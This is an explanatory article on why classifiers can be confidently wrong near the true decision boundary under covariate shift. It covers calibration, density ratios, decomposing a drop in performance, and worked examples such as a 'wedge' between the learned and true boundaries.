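# Why classifiers can be confidently wrong near the true decision boundary when their inputs shift

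## Classifier probabilities, calibration and covariate shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers also give a probability for each label, and people act on these probabilities. A clinic might send a patient home at a 2% probability of disease and order a scan at 30%. The classifier learns to estimate these probabilities from training examples, and its estimates can be badly off for inputs unlike those examples. For example, it can give a high probability to the wrong label for inputs close to where the correct label changes, mostly in regions where it had few or no training examples.

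### From an input to a probability

A two-class classifier computes a single number from the input x, the logit z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns the logit into the probability of label 1, and the remaining probability goes to label 0. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 2 means odds of e², about 7.4 to 1, in favour of label 1, and a logit of −2 means the same odds against it.

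Suppose a classifier predicts whether a patient has a disease from one blood marker x, with the logit z = 2x − 6. At x = 3 the logit is 0 and the predicted probability of disease is 50%. At x = 4 the logit is 2 and the probability is 88%, and at x = 5 the logit is 4 and the probability is 98%. The classifier predicts whichever label has the higher probability, and its confidence is that probability. With two labels, confidence therefore runs from 50% to 100%, and a logit of −4 gives 98% confidence that the patient does not have the disease.

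With more than two labels, the classifier computes one logit per label. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two labels, the softmax probability of each label equals the sigmoid of its logit minus the other label's logit.

### Training by average log loss

Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, here the 2 and the −6, until the average log loss on examples with known labels is small. The log loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the example's label.

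| Logit | Probability of label 1 | Log loss if the label is 1 | Log loss if the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. At large logits, the loss from a mistake is about as large as the logit. This pushes the classifier towards the true probabilities. If 70% of the patients with some value of x are ill, a classifier that predicts a 90% chance of illness for them has an expected loss of 0.76. Predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and predicting 70% gives the minimum, 0.61. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) states the general result that, in expectation, log loss is lowest only when the classifier reproduces the true label probabilities.

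"In expectation" means averaged over the distribution from which the inputs come. Training minimises the average loss over a finite list of examples, so an input that is absent from the list has no effect on that average. Suppose all the training patients had a marker between 1 and 5. For a new patient with x = 8, the formula still gives a logit of 10 and a probability above 99.99%. Another formula could match this one up to x = 5 and then bend back to a logit of 0 at x = 8. It would have the same average loss but would give the new patient a probability of 50%. The classifier's output at x = 8 therefore depends on the family of functions its designers chose and on how the training procedure picks among them.

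This way of training assumes that the people to whom a clinic later applies the classifier come from the same population as the training examples (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*). Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its error on a random part of their data that they set aside, but this does not test the assumption because the set-aside part has the same gaps as the rest. A dataset from elsewhere is a better check, though it may share the gaps too. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in both datasets.

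### Covariate shift and the density ratio

The training distribution is the distribution of the inputs the classifier learned from, and the shifted distribution is that of the inputs it meets later. Write P(x) for how common an input is and P(y|x) for the probability of label y given that input. Covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable) is the case in which the first changes and the second does not:

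P_shifted(x) ≠ P_train(x), while P_shifted(y|x) = P_train(y|x).

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the idea of covariate shift in 2000, according to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025). The standard everyday example, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) also uses, is hospitals. Their patients differ in age and background, but the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on patients near a university might be used in a town of retired people. The town has many more 70-year-olds, but a 70-year-old with given test results is as likely to be ill in one place as in the other.

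The right probability for each input is therefore the same before and after the shift, so a classifier that had learned the true probabilities at every age would need no correction. Problems arise at ages for which it had little training data. Dockès and colleagues show this with data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, and models trained on younger people did worse on older people than models trained on an older sample.

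A change in the labelling rule is a different problem from covariate shift. If doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, a patient with the same test results may count as healthy one year and ill the next, so P(y|x) itself has changed. Old labels are then wrong under the new rule, however many there are, whereas under covariate shift they remain correct. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which includes both problems. Its example is a spam filter that receives new types of spam. This is covariate shift if users would always have called the new messages spam, but P(y|x) has changed if users have revised what they count as spam.

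Covariate shift can be hard to distinguish from other shifts in practice, because the distinction depends on what x contains. Dockès and colleagues describe a model that estimates the size of a tumour from a CT scan. The image depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. If researchers discard noisy images, the mix of images changes but the relation between image and tumour size does not, so this is covariate shift. But if patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the study, the same image goes with a different average tumour size in the study than in the clinic. This is not covariate shift, even though the disease is unchanged, because the dose is not among the model's inputs.

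The density ratio measures how far the mix of inputs has moved at a given x:

r(x) = P_shifted(x) / P_train(x),

with the shifted distribution on top. If people over 65 make up 5% of the training distribution and 40% of the shifted one, the ratio for that group is 8. If people under 30 go from 50% to 10%, theirs is 0.2. The ratio also converts averages: the average loss under the shifted distribution equals the average, under the training distribution, of the loss times r(x). A given error rate among the over-65s thus counts eight times as much after the shift.

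Importance weighting, a common remedy, uses this identity directly by multiplying each training example's loss by its density ratio. It needs examples to weight, so no weights can turn a dataset of men into one that includes women, as Dockès and colleagues point out. The ratio for women would be infinite. The ratio can also grow without limit when there is no outright gap in the training data. For example, if the training inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and the shifted inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, then r(x) = e^(2x − 2), which is 1 at x = 1, about 55 at x = 3 and about 3,000 at x = 5. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, much of the earlier work assumed that the ratio was bounded or known exactly.

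### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same confidence, the share of correct predictions equals that confidence. Of 100 predictions at 80%, about 80 should be right. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use rain forecasts to show why this is useful. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true probability of rain does best to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, someone who has only the forecast does best to apply the same rule to it, even if it is far from the true probability on a particular day.

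A classifier is overconfident on a group of inputs if its average confidence on that group is higher than its accuracy. The group has to be stated because the same classifier can be overconfident on older patients and underconfident on younger ones.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If a classifier makes five predictions at 60% confidence and gets four right, then makes five at 90% and gets three right, its accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 60% in the second. The gaps are 20 and 30 points, so the ECE is 25 points.

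Over all ten predictions, though, average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 70%, so the classifier is overconfident by only 5 points. Underconfidence in the lower bin cancels most of the overconfidence in the upper one. With a single bin, the ECE would also drop to 5 points. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) list this dependence on the bins among the measure's known faults, along with a tendency to overestimate calibration error. The example shows why small samples lead to overestimates. Five predictions at 90% confidence can be 80% or 100% correct but never 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap of at least 10 points in that bin. Berta and colleagues also split calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which are 15 and 10 points in the example.

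Even a perfect calibration score doesn't guarantee that the probability is right for each input, because calibration is an average over all inputs given the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, exactly 60% of whom have it. But the group may consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do. The 60% figure is then wrong for every patient, and it is correct as an average only for that mix of the two subgroups.

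Gopalan and Hu give the extreme case of a forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but contain no information specific to tomorrow. Gopalan and Hu also describe a disease model that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to move the overall figure much. Log loss is more sensitive to such differences. In the cancer example, predicting 60% for everyone gives an average log loss of 0.67, while predicting the true 100% and 20% for the two subgroups gives 0.25, though both sets of probabilities are calibrated.

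Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all logits by the same positive number T, which developers choose to minimise log loss on held-out labelled data. This changes the confidence but not the predicted label. In a binary classifier with T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, which lowers the probability from 98% to 88%, while a logit of 0 stays at 0.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call temperature scaling the most popular method for calibrating classifiers, and prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that leaves every prediction unchanged. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%, but they assumed that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution.

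Temperature scaling cannot move the point at which a classifier switches from one label to the other, because a logit of 0 stays at 0. For the blood-marker classifier that point is x = 3, where its confidence is 50%, the lowest possible value. At x = 3.1, its confidence is still only 55%. A classifier therefore has little confidence in any errors it makes this close to its learned boundary, where it gives both labels 50%. It can still be confidently wrong near the true boundary, where the two labels are in fact equally likely, because the two boundaries can be in different places.

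## What makes a region hard, and how two boundaries come apart

Inputs near the true boundary are hard to classify, but that doesn't always mean a classifier should be unsure about them. People call a region hard for at least three reasons, and only the first is a reason for low confidence: the labels there may be noisy, meaning that the true probability is near 50%; there may be few training examples; or the labelling rule may be more complicated there than elsewhere, for example because the more likely label changes back and forth over short distances. If a region has few training examples or a complicated rule but no noise, each input's label is certain, and a perfect classifier would be fully confident throughout.

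### Noise, scarce examples and complicated rules

Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, traces difficulty to the same three sources and calls them class ambiguity, sample sparsity and boundary complexity. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), a survey, credits this division to an earlier paper by Ho and Basu. In Ho's example of ambiguity, the lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape in many fonts, so a classifier that receives only the shape cannot tell them apart.

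Noise can occur without the other two difficulties. Suppose the training data contain a million such shapes, half of them letters and half numerals. Examples are plentiful and the rule is simple, because the probability is always 50%. A classifier can learn this probability almost exactly. It will mislabel half of the shapes, but with 50% confidence, so it is calibrated.

Noise can also come from mistakes in recording the labels. If clerks flip 20% of two-class labels at random, a true probability of 98% becomes a recorded probability of 79%, but 50% stays at 50%. A classifier that learns from these records will be less confident than it should be, but its boundary will be in the right place. If the clerks instead record 30% of the ill patients as healthy and make no other mistakes, the recorded probability of illness reaches 50% only where the true probability is 71%, so the boundary moves.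 Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, call these two kinds of error uniform and asymmetric mislabelling. They found that research on detecting hard examples mostly tests the uniform kind, although real mistakes are often asymmetric.

Scarce training data does not necessarily cause errors. The blood-marker classifier had no training patients above x = 5, but its probabilities there are correct if the true log odds of disease continue along the same line. That isn't guaranteed, and Ho writes that when there are too few samples to constrain a classifier, its decisions on unseen inputs can be "largely arbitrary".

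An input is atypical if it has low density under the training distribution. Seedat and colleagues use the word only for rare inputs that the training distribution can still produce, such as a photograph from an unusual angle. They call an input out-of-distribution if the training distribution cannot produce it, such as a picture of a dog in a dataset of digits. The ratio of shifted density to training density is large for the photograph if such angles become common, and infinite for the dog picture. Developers may want to filter out the dog picture, but they should keep the photograph and perhaps collect more like it.

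A complicated rule can also be the only source of difficulty. Ho gives the example of a checkerboard on which two classes occupy alternating squares. Suppose it has 64 squares with 1,000 training examples in each, and no label is wrong. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example will make mistakes only near the edges of squares, whereas one with a straight boundary will get about half of all inputs wrong. The difficulty of the checkerboard therefore depends on the model family, unlike that of the letter "l".

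If we had only a few examples from the checkerboard, and they all happened to come from squares of one class on the left and squares of the other class on the right, a straight line would separate them perfectly. Ho notes that a complex problem can appear "deceptively simple" in this way when samples from many isolated subclasses are missing. A sparse sample can also make a straight boundary look curved.

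Experiments with neural networks support treating these as separate difficulties. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced each one in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They assigned a random wrong label to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To vary complexity, they mixed these photographs with handwritten digits, which are easier to classify. To vary rarity, they used 20 classes of images with five subclasses each, and cut the five to 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images.

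They then trained a network on half of the data until it reproduced every label, continued training on the other half, and recorded when it stopped reproducing each label from the first half. It soon stopped reproducing the wrong labels, but it stopped more slowly on rare examples and not at all on complex ones. When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, this measure identified the mislabelled examples with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Measures taken from the first stage of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90, partly because the network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones. But the first-stage measures were a better guide to how common a subclass was, which the new measure indicated poorly. A single score for "hardness" would therefore have missed either the wrong labels or the rare subclasses.

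An input can also be hard without any sign of it in the network. In the photographs of birds that *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) discusses, small garden birds were the easiest for the network, while birds in flight against a blue background looked like aeroplanes. The network processed images that resembled another class much as it processed easy ones.

### Splitting a drop in performance into three parts

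When a classifier does worse on new inputs than on its training distribution, the right remedy depends on the cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the drop in performance into parts due to inputs that are harder but familiar from training, a changed labelling rule, and inputs that were rare or unseen in training.

Write R_train(x) for the classifier's expected loss at input x if labels follow the training distribution's P(y|x), and R_shifted(x) for the same quantity under the shifted distribution's P(y|x). The loss can be log loss, or it can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, in which case its average is the error rate. Let S be a distribution over inputs that are common both before and after the shift, and let E with a subscript stand for the average over that distribution. The increase in average loss is then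 the sum of:

- harder but familiar inputs: E_S[R_train(x)] − E_train[R_train(x)]
- changed labelling rule: E_S[R_shifted(x) − R_train(x)]
- rare or unseen inputs: E_shifted[R_shifted(x)] − E_S[R_shifted(x)]

The two averages over S appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave exactly the total increase. A simpler version, which Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, take as their starting point, has only two terms. It applies the training distribution's labelling rule to all the later inputs, and then switches to the new rule. The difficulty is that R_train(x) has no definite value at inputs that the training distribution never produces. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two labelling rules only on the shared distribution S, whose density is

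s(x) ∝ P_train(x) · P_shifted(x) / (P_train(x) + P_shifted(x)).

It is high where both densities are high and zero where either is zero. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which people over 65 go from 5% to 40% of the inputs. The error rates are invented and do not change with the shift.

| Age group | Share in training | Share in S | Share after the shift | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
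| Under 30 | 50% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 to 65 | 45% | 65% | 50% | 20% |
| Over 65 | 5% | 12% | 40% | 40% |
| Average error | 16.0% | 20.2% | 27.0% | |

The error rate rises by 11 points. The decomposition attributes 4.2 points to harder but familiar inputs, none to a changed rule, and 6.8 to rare or unseen inputs. Yet both increases occur because the later population is older. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary. Their conclusions changed little when they tried other definitions of S.

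In practice nobody has a sample from S, so the method reweights the samples that exist. It trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from later ones, using equal numbers of each. The weight of a training example is the second classifier's estimated probability that it is a later input. In the table, that is 40 / (5 + 40), or 89%, for someone over 65 and 17% for someone under 30. These weights never exceed 1, whereas density ratios can.

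Cai and colleagues' main example is a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on people in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%.

| Part of the drop | Estimate (points) | Standard error (range over three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar inputs | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.96 |
| Changed labelling rule | 6.29 | 0.97 to 1.17 |
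| Rare or unseen inputs | 1.35 | 0.68 to 0.86 |

About three quarters of the drop thus came from a changed labelling rule, and only this part is clearly different from zero. Cai and colleagues had created this shift themselves by leaving education out of the inputs, so the result is a check on the method. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so two people with identical census entries had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education and trained a new classifier on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The missing contrast dose in the tumour example of Dockès and colleagues had the same effect.

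Two further experiments changed only the ages in the training data. A classifier trained only on people up to 25 did much worse on the general population, and the decomposition attributed 17.2 points of the drop to rare or unseen inputs and almost nothing to the other two parts. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many people up to 25, the drop was smaller, with 5.2 points attributed to rare or unseen inputs and 2.0 to harder but familiar ones. Giving the older people more weight in training then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

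The three parts of the decomposition do not match the three senses of "hard". The first part measures whether familiar inputs with a high loss have become more common, but the loss at an input can be high because its label is noisy or because the model cannot represent a complicated rule. The third part is similarly ambiguous. Cai and colleagues expected employment to be easier to predict for people up to 25, since most are still in school, so some of the 17 points may be a loss that any classifier would have on older people. The third part can also include an undetected change in the labelling rule, because outside the shared inputs there is no old rule to compare with the new one.

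In real tabular data, the labelling rule often changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition to 169 pairs of training and testing distributions, such as two US states, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of the pairs, a changed labelling rule accounted for more than half of the drop. They suggest that missing inputs explain this. An income classifier trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 once its inputs included how well a person speaks English. Of seven shifts they selected for closer study, only two came mainly from a change in the mix of inputs. One was a change from 2010 to 2017, and they created the other by oversampling young people in training. They expect changed rules to be less common for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what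 determines the label. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) has since applied the same decomposition to a newer classifier for tabular data.

So an accuracy drop on a table of census data is weak evidence of covariate shift. The attribution also depends on what is used as x, as an experiment with satellite images shows. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with one trained by DANN, a method that pushes the network towards internal features that look alike for training and later images. They used these features as x instead of the images.

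| Part of the drop (points) | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar features | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between features and labels | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Rare or unseen features | 4.62 | 1.49 |

DANN made later images look familiar to the network, as intended, but the total drop was still 7.0 points, compared with 7.4. The same features now went with different labels before and after the shift, so the drop had moved from one part of the total to another. An input can look familiar to a network because the network has discarded the information that made it different.

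### A wedge of confident errors

Covariate shift rules out a changed labelling rule, and a small invented example is enough to show how a classifier can then be confidently wrong near the true boundary. There are two input variables, x1 and x2, and the true probability of label 1 is

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(4(x2 − b)), where b = 0 if x1 ≤ 0 and b = x1 if x1 > 0.

The true boundary is the line x2 = b. It is horizontal at height 0 until x1 = 0, then rises at 45 degrees. Label 1 is more likely above the line, and label 0 is more likely below it.

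Suppose all training examples have x1 below 0, and the model is logistic regression, whose logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In this region the true logit is 4·x2, which the model can match exactly by giving x1 a weight of 0 and x2 a weight of 4. With enough examples it will learn σ(4·x2). This classifier gives every input in the training distribution its true probability, so a held-out sample would show no miscalibration beyond chance, and temperature scaling would leave the logits unchanged.

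The learned boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 0, including on the right side. The table shows points along the vertical line x1 = 1.5, which is on that side.

| x2 | Classifier's probability of label 1 | True probability of label 1 | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 88% | 0.95 |
| 1.5 (true boundary) | 99.8% | 50% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 3.54 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2% | 2.09 |
| 0 (learned boundary) | 50% | 0.2% | 0.69 |
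| −0.5 | 12% | 0.03% | 0.13 |

At the point (1.5, 1), the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 98%, but the true probability is 12%. When the label is 0, which happens 88% of the time, the classifier's log loss is 4.02. In the other 12% of cases the loss is only 0.02, so the expected loss is 0.88 × 4.02 + 0.12 × 0.02, or about 3.5. Predicting 50% would give an expected loss of 0.69, and predicting the true probability would give 0.37. At (1.5, 1.5), which is on the true boundary, the two labels are equally likely, but the classifier is 99.8% confident.

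The classifier's logit depends only on an input's distance from the learned boundary, the line x2 = 0. At x1 = 1.5, the true boundary is 1.5 units above that line. An input on the learned boundary there almost certainly has label 0, but the classifier gives each label a probability of 50%.

The classifier predicts the less likely label in the wedge between the two boundaries, where x2 is above 0 but below x1. The wedge starts at x1 = 0 and widens to the right. Along its upper edge, the true boundary, both labels are equally likely, yet the classifier's confidence rises from 73% at x1 = 0.25 to 88% at 0.5 and 98% at 1. Its confidence on these inputs is therefore highest where they are farthest from its training data. Averaged evenly over the vertical slice of the wedge at x1 = 1.5, its confidence is 88% and its accuracy 12%. Outside the wedge it predicts the likelier label, but it is overconfident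 above the wedge and underconfident below it.

The classifier makes errors in the wedge because the true boundary bends and the training data lacks examples that would show the bend. If the true boundary had continued horizontally, the same classifier trained on the same data would have been right everywhere. Label noise doesn't explain the errors, since labels near the true boundary are no noisier on the right than on the left, and the label at (1.5, 0.5) is 98% certain.

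Suppose that after the shift half of the inputs come from the old training distribution and half from the right side. In the decomposition of Cai and colleagues, the shared distribution S is then identical to the training distribution, and the whole increase in loss falls under rare or unseen inputs.

However, a wedge can be hard to notice in average accuracy. If 3% of later inputs fall in a region like the slice at x1 = 1.5, where accuracy is 12% and the best possible accuracy is 88%, overall accuracy is only about 2 points lower than it could be. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier for hospital readmissions with an accuracy of 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. They point out that this difference may not matter clinically but can conceal a harmful drop in a subgroup. Their method therefore searches for subgroups with a large drop in accuracy before it tries to explain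 it. The method needs labelled examples from the new hospital.

Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, give an example close to the wedge. They drew 50 training inputs and 100 later inputs from two overlapping normal distributions in two dimensions. The true boundary was the same tilted straight line for both, and they flipped 10% of the labels at random. Logistic regression learned an incorrect boundary and was very certain on both sides of it. Importance weighting made the transition less abrupt but left the classifier very certain towards the corners. Two other methods, which lower confidence where training data are scarce, had a better log loss on the later inputs, but none of the four methods recovered the true line.

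This example is stronger than the wedge in one respect. Logistic regression can represent a tilted straight line, so the error didn't arise because the model was too simple to match the true boundary. A few examples from one part of the space, some of them mislabelled, were enough to tilt the learned line the wrong way. In the wedge, the error remains however large the training sample is.

### The right boundary with too steep a slope

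A classifier can also be overconfident when its boundary is exactly right. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) gives an example with a single input x between −1 and 1. The true probability of label 1 is σ(x), and the model predicts σ(5x). Both are 50% at x = 0, so the learned and true boundaries coincide, but everywhere else the model's logit is five times the true logit.

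| x | Model's probability of label 1 | True probability of label 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 62% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 99% | 73% | 0.26 |

The gap is zero at the boundary, reaches its maximum of about 0.31 near x = 0.6, and then shrinks a little because the model's probability cannot rise much further while the true one still can. The same is true for negative x, with the labels exchanged. The model predicts the more likely label everywhere, so no other classifier could be more accurate on these inputs. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic make the general point that a classifier with the best possible accuracy can still have arbitrarily bad calibration. One example is a classifier that always gives 100% to the more likely label.

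Excess steepness can still make a model's probabilities worse than a guess of 50%. At x = 1, the model's expected log loss is 1.35, compared with 0.69 for that guess and 0.58 for the true probability. This matters to someone who acts on the probabilities, but not to someone who only needs a label.

Temperature scaling with T = 5 repairs this error completely, because the logit 5x becomes x and the model is correct for every input. No temperature can fully repair the error in the wedge. At (1.5, 1), dividing the classifier's logit by 4 lowers its probability for the wrong label from 98% to 73% and its expected loss from 3.5 to 1.2. Larger values of T bring the loss closer to 0.69 but never below it, because the classifier still favours the wrong label.

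The two errors can occur together, since confidence depends on both the distance to the learned boundary and how steeply the logit rises with that distance. If the classifier in the wedge example had learned a logit of 8·x2 instead of 4·x2, it would give the wrong label at (1.5, 1) a probability of 99.97%. With a logit of x2, it would give that label 73%. The wedge would have the same shape with all three slopes.

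Labelled examples from the new region can help tell the errors apart. A two-class classifier that predicts the more likely label everywhere has an expected accuracy of at least 50% on any group of inputs chosen without looking at their labels. So if a classifier has 88% confidence and 12% accuracy on a reasonably large group, as in the slice of the wedge at x1 = 1.5, its boundary must be in the wrong place. An accuracy of 62% at 92% confidence is harder to interpret, because it could come from a slope that is too steep, as at x = 0.5 in the example above, or from a group in which only some of the inputs lie in a wedge.

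## Why the learned boundary goes wrong where training data are sparse

A classifier can learn the wrong boundary because it had too few examples to locate the right one, because its model family doesn't contain the right one, or because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and training produced a wrong one. These errors tend to be largest where training examples are rare. More data from the training distribution will shrink an error caused by a small sample, but it can leave the other two unchanged.

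### Too few examples to locate the boundary

The logit in logistic regression can be written as w · x, where w is the vector of weights. The boundary is perpendicular to w, so the direction of w determines where the boundary lies, while its length determines how steeply the logit rises with distance from the boundary. Weights estimated from a finite sample are slightly off in both direction and length, so the boundary can be in the wrong place and the slope too steep even if the true log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs.

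Researchers often attribute overconfidence to the size of neural networks. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit every training label, and it can then lower its log loss further simply by making its logits larger. But Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression is overconfident too, even with many more examples than weights. In their setting, the labels follow a logistic model exactly, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and training minimises log loss without any penalty on large weights. Write d for the number of weights and n for the number of training examples. If both grow while d/n stays at a small fixed value, then at every confidence p between 50% and 100%

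p − (accuracy at confidence p) ≈ C_p · d/n,

where C_p is a positive number that depends on p and on the length of the true weight vector. If that length is 1, their formula for C_p gives about 1.5 at 80% confidence. With 100 training examples per weight, the classifier's 80% predictions are then right about 78.5% of the time. Its weights point about 12 degrees away from the true ones and are about 3% too long.

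These two errors determine the overconfidence exactly. Let θ be the angle between the learned and the true weights, L_true and L_learned their lengths, and z the logit that corresponds to confidence p. Bai and colleagues show that

accuracy at p = E[σ((L_true / L_learned) · cos θ · z + L_true · sin θ · Z)],

where Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it.

To derive this, we split each input into a part along the learned weights and a part perpendicular to them. The learned logit is L_learned times the first part, so all inputs with the logit z have the same first part, z / L_learned. The true weights point in a slightly different direction, so the true logit is L_true · cos θ times the first part plus L_true · sin θ times the perpendicular part. The classifier's output doesn't depend on the perpendicular part, so among inputs with the same confidence, that part still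 follows a standard normal distribution. Averaging the true probability over this distribution gives the accuracy.

For example, suppose both weight vectors have length 2, the angle between them is 20 degrees and the confidence is 95% (a logit of 2.94). The first term in the formula is 0.94 × 2.94, or 2.77, and the second is 0.68 · Z. Without the second term, accuracy would be 94.1%. The second term averages zero but still lowers accuracy to 92.9%, because the sigmoid flattens at high logits. Raising a logit of 2.77 by 1 adds 3.7 points to the probability, while lowering it by 1 subtracts 8.7.

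Bai and colleagues call logistic regression "inherently over-confident", but their theorem applies to training without a penalty on large weights, in models whose number of weights grows with the data. They note that adding such a penalty generally reduces the calibration error if it shortens the weight vector without turning it too far from the true direction. If the number of weights stays fixed as the number of examples grows, the remaining error at a given confidence is about as likely to be underconfidence as overconfidence.

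The shape of the sigmoid also affects whether the classifier is overconfident. When Bai and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a curve that first steepens and only later flattens, the classifier was underconfident, but only at confidences between 50% and 51%. Any curve that rises towards 100% must flatten somewhere, so in their setting a classifier cannot be underconfident at every confidence level.

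In simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 training examples, the measured overconfidence was almost identical to the theory's prediction. Bai and colleagues also trained logistic regression on 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, whose pixels are nothing like independent normal variables, and the classifier was again overconfident. It was even more overconfident when they replaced the real labels with labels generated by a logistic model. Logistic regression was then exactly the right model family, so a wrong one can't explain the overconfidence in that case.

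### The same classifier after a covariate shift

In the theorem of Bai and colleagues, the classifier meets new inputs from the training distribution. Their formula needs only a small change to cover a simple covariate shift, which their paper doesn't consider. Suppose that the later inputs vary s times as much as the training inputs in every direction perpendicular to the learned weights, and that the true weights stay the same. The perpendicular part is then s · Z instead of Z, and

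accuracy at p = E[σ((L_true / L_learned) · cos θ · z + s · L_true · sin θ · Z)].

This average has no simple closed form, but a standard approximation is E[σ(m + tZ)] ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πt²/8)). In the example with 20 degrees and lengths of 2, m is 2.77 and t is 0.68 · s. For s = 3, t is 2.05 and the square root is 1.63, so the accuracy is about σ(1.70), or 85%.

| Stretch s | Confidence | Accuracy | Share of these inputs beyond the true boundary |
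|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 95% | 93% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 9% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% | 21% |

Stretching the inputs perpendicular to the learned weights doesn't change the learned logits. The classifier therefore gives 95% confidence exactly as often as before the shift, and nobody could detect the problem from its outputs alone.

The last column shows that the kind of error changes. Before the shift, the classifier puts almost all inputs at this confidence on the correct side of the true boundary, and is wrong only when the less likely label occurs. At s = 5, about a fifth of them lie between the two boundaries, where the classifier predicts the less likely label. The region between the boundaries is again a wedge, but here it results from a small training sample. The boundaries cross at the centre of the training data at an angle of 20 degrees, so the gap between them is narrow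 where most training examples are and widens with distance from the centre. Stretching the inputs moves more of them to where the gap is wide.

Temperature scaling on held-out data from the training distribution would give T = 1.16 and lower the confidence from 95% to 93%. The lower confidence is correct before the shift but 17 points too high at s = 5, where T would have to be about 2.5.

The theory predicts an angle of roughly 20 degrees for a true weight length of 2 and a dozen training examples per weight. (Without a penalty, the learned weights would also be too long, but the example doesn't include this effect.) With ten times as many examples of the same kind, the angle would shrink to between 6 and 7 degrees, and accuracy at s = 5 would rise to about 92%. So a modest error in the angle, which lowers accuracy at this confidence by about 2 points on the training distribution, can lower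 it much more after a shift.

### Overconfidence on atypical inputs

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Beyond Confidence* that, even without a shift, logistic regression is more overconfident on inputs farther from the centre of the training data. They use the same setting as Bai and colleagues and measure how atypical an input is by half its squared distance from the centre, which for standard normal inputs equals minus the logarithm of the density, up to a constant. When the inputs are sorted into equally large groups from most typical to most atypical, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at least zero in the most typical group and increases from each group to the next.

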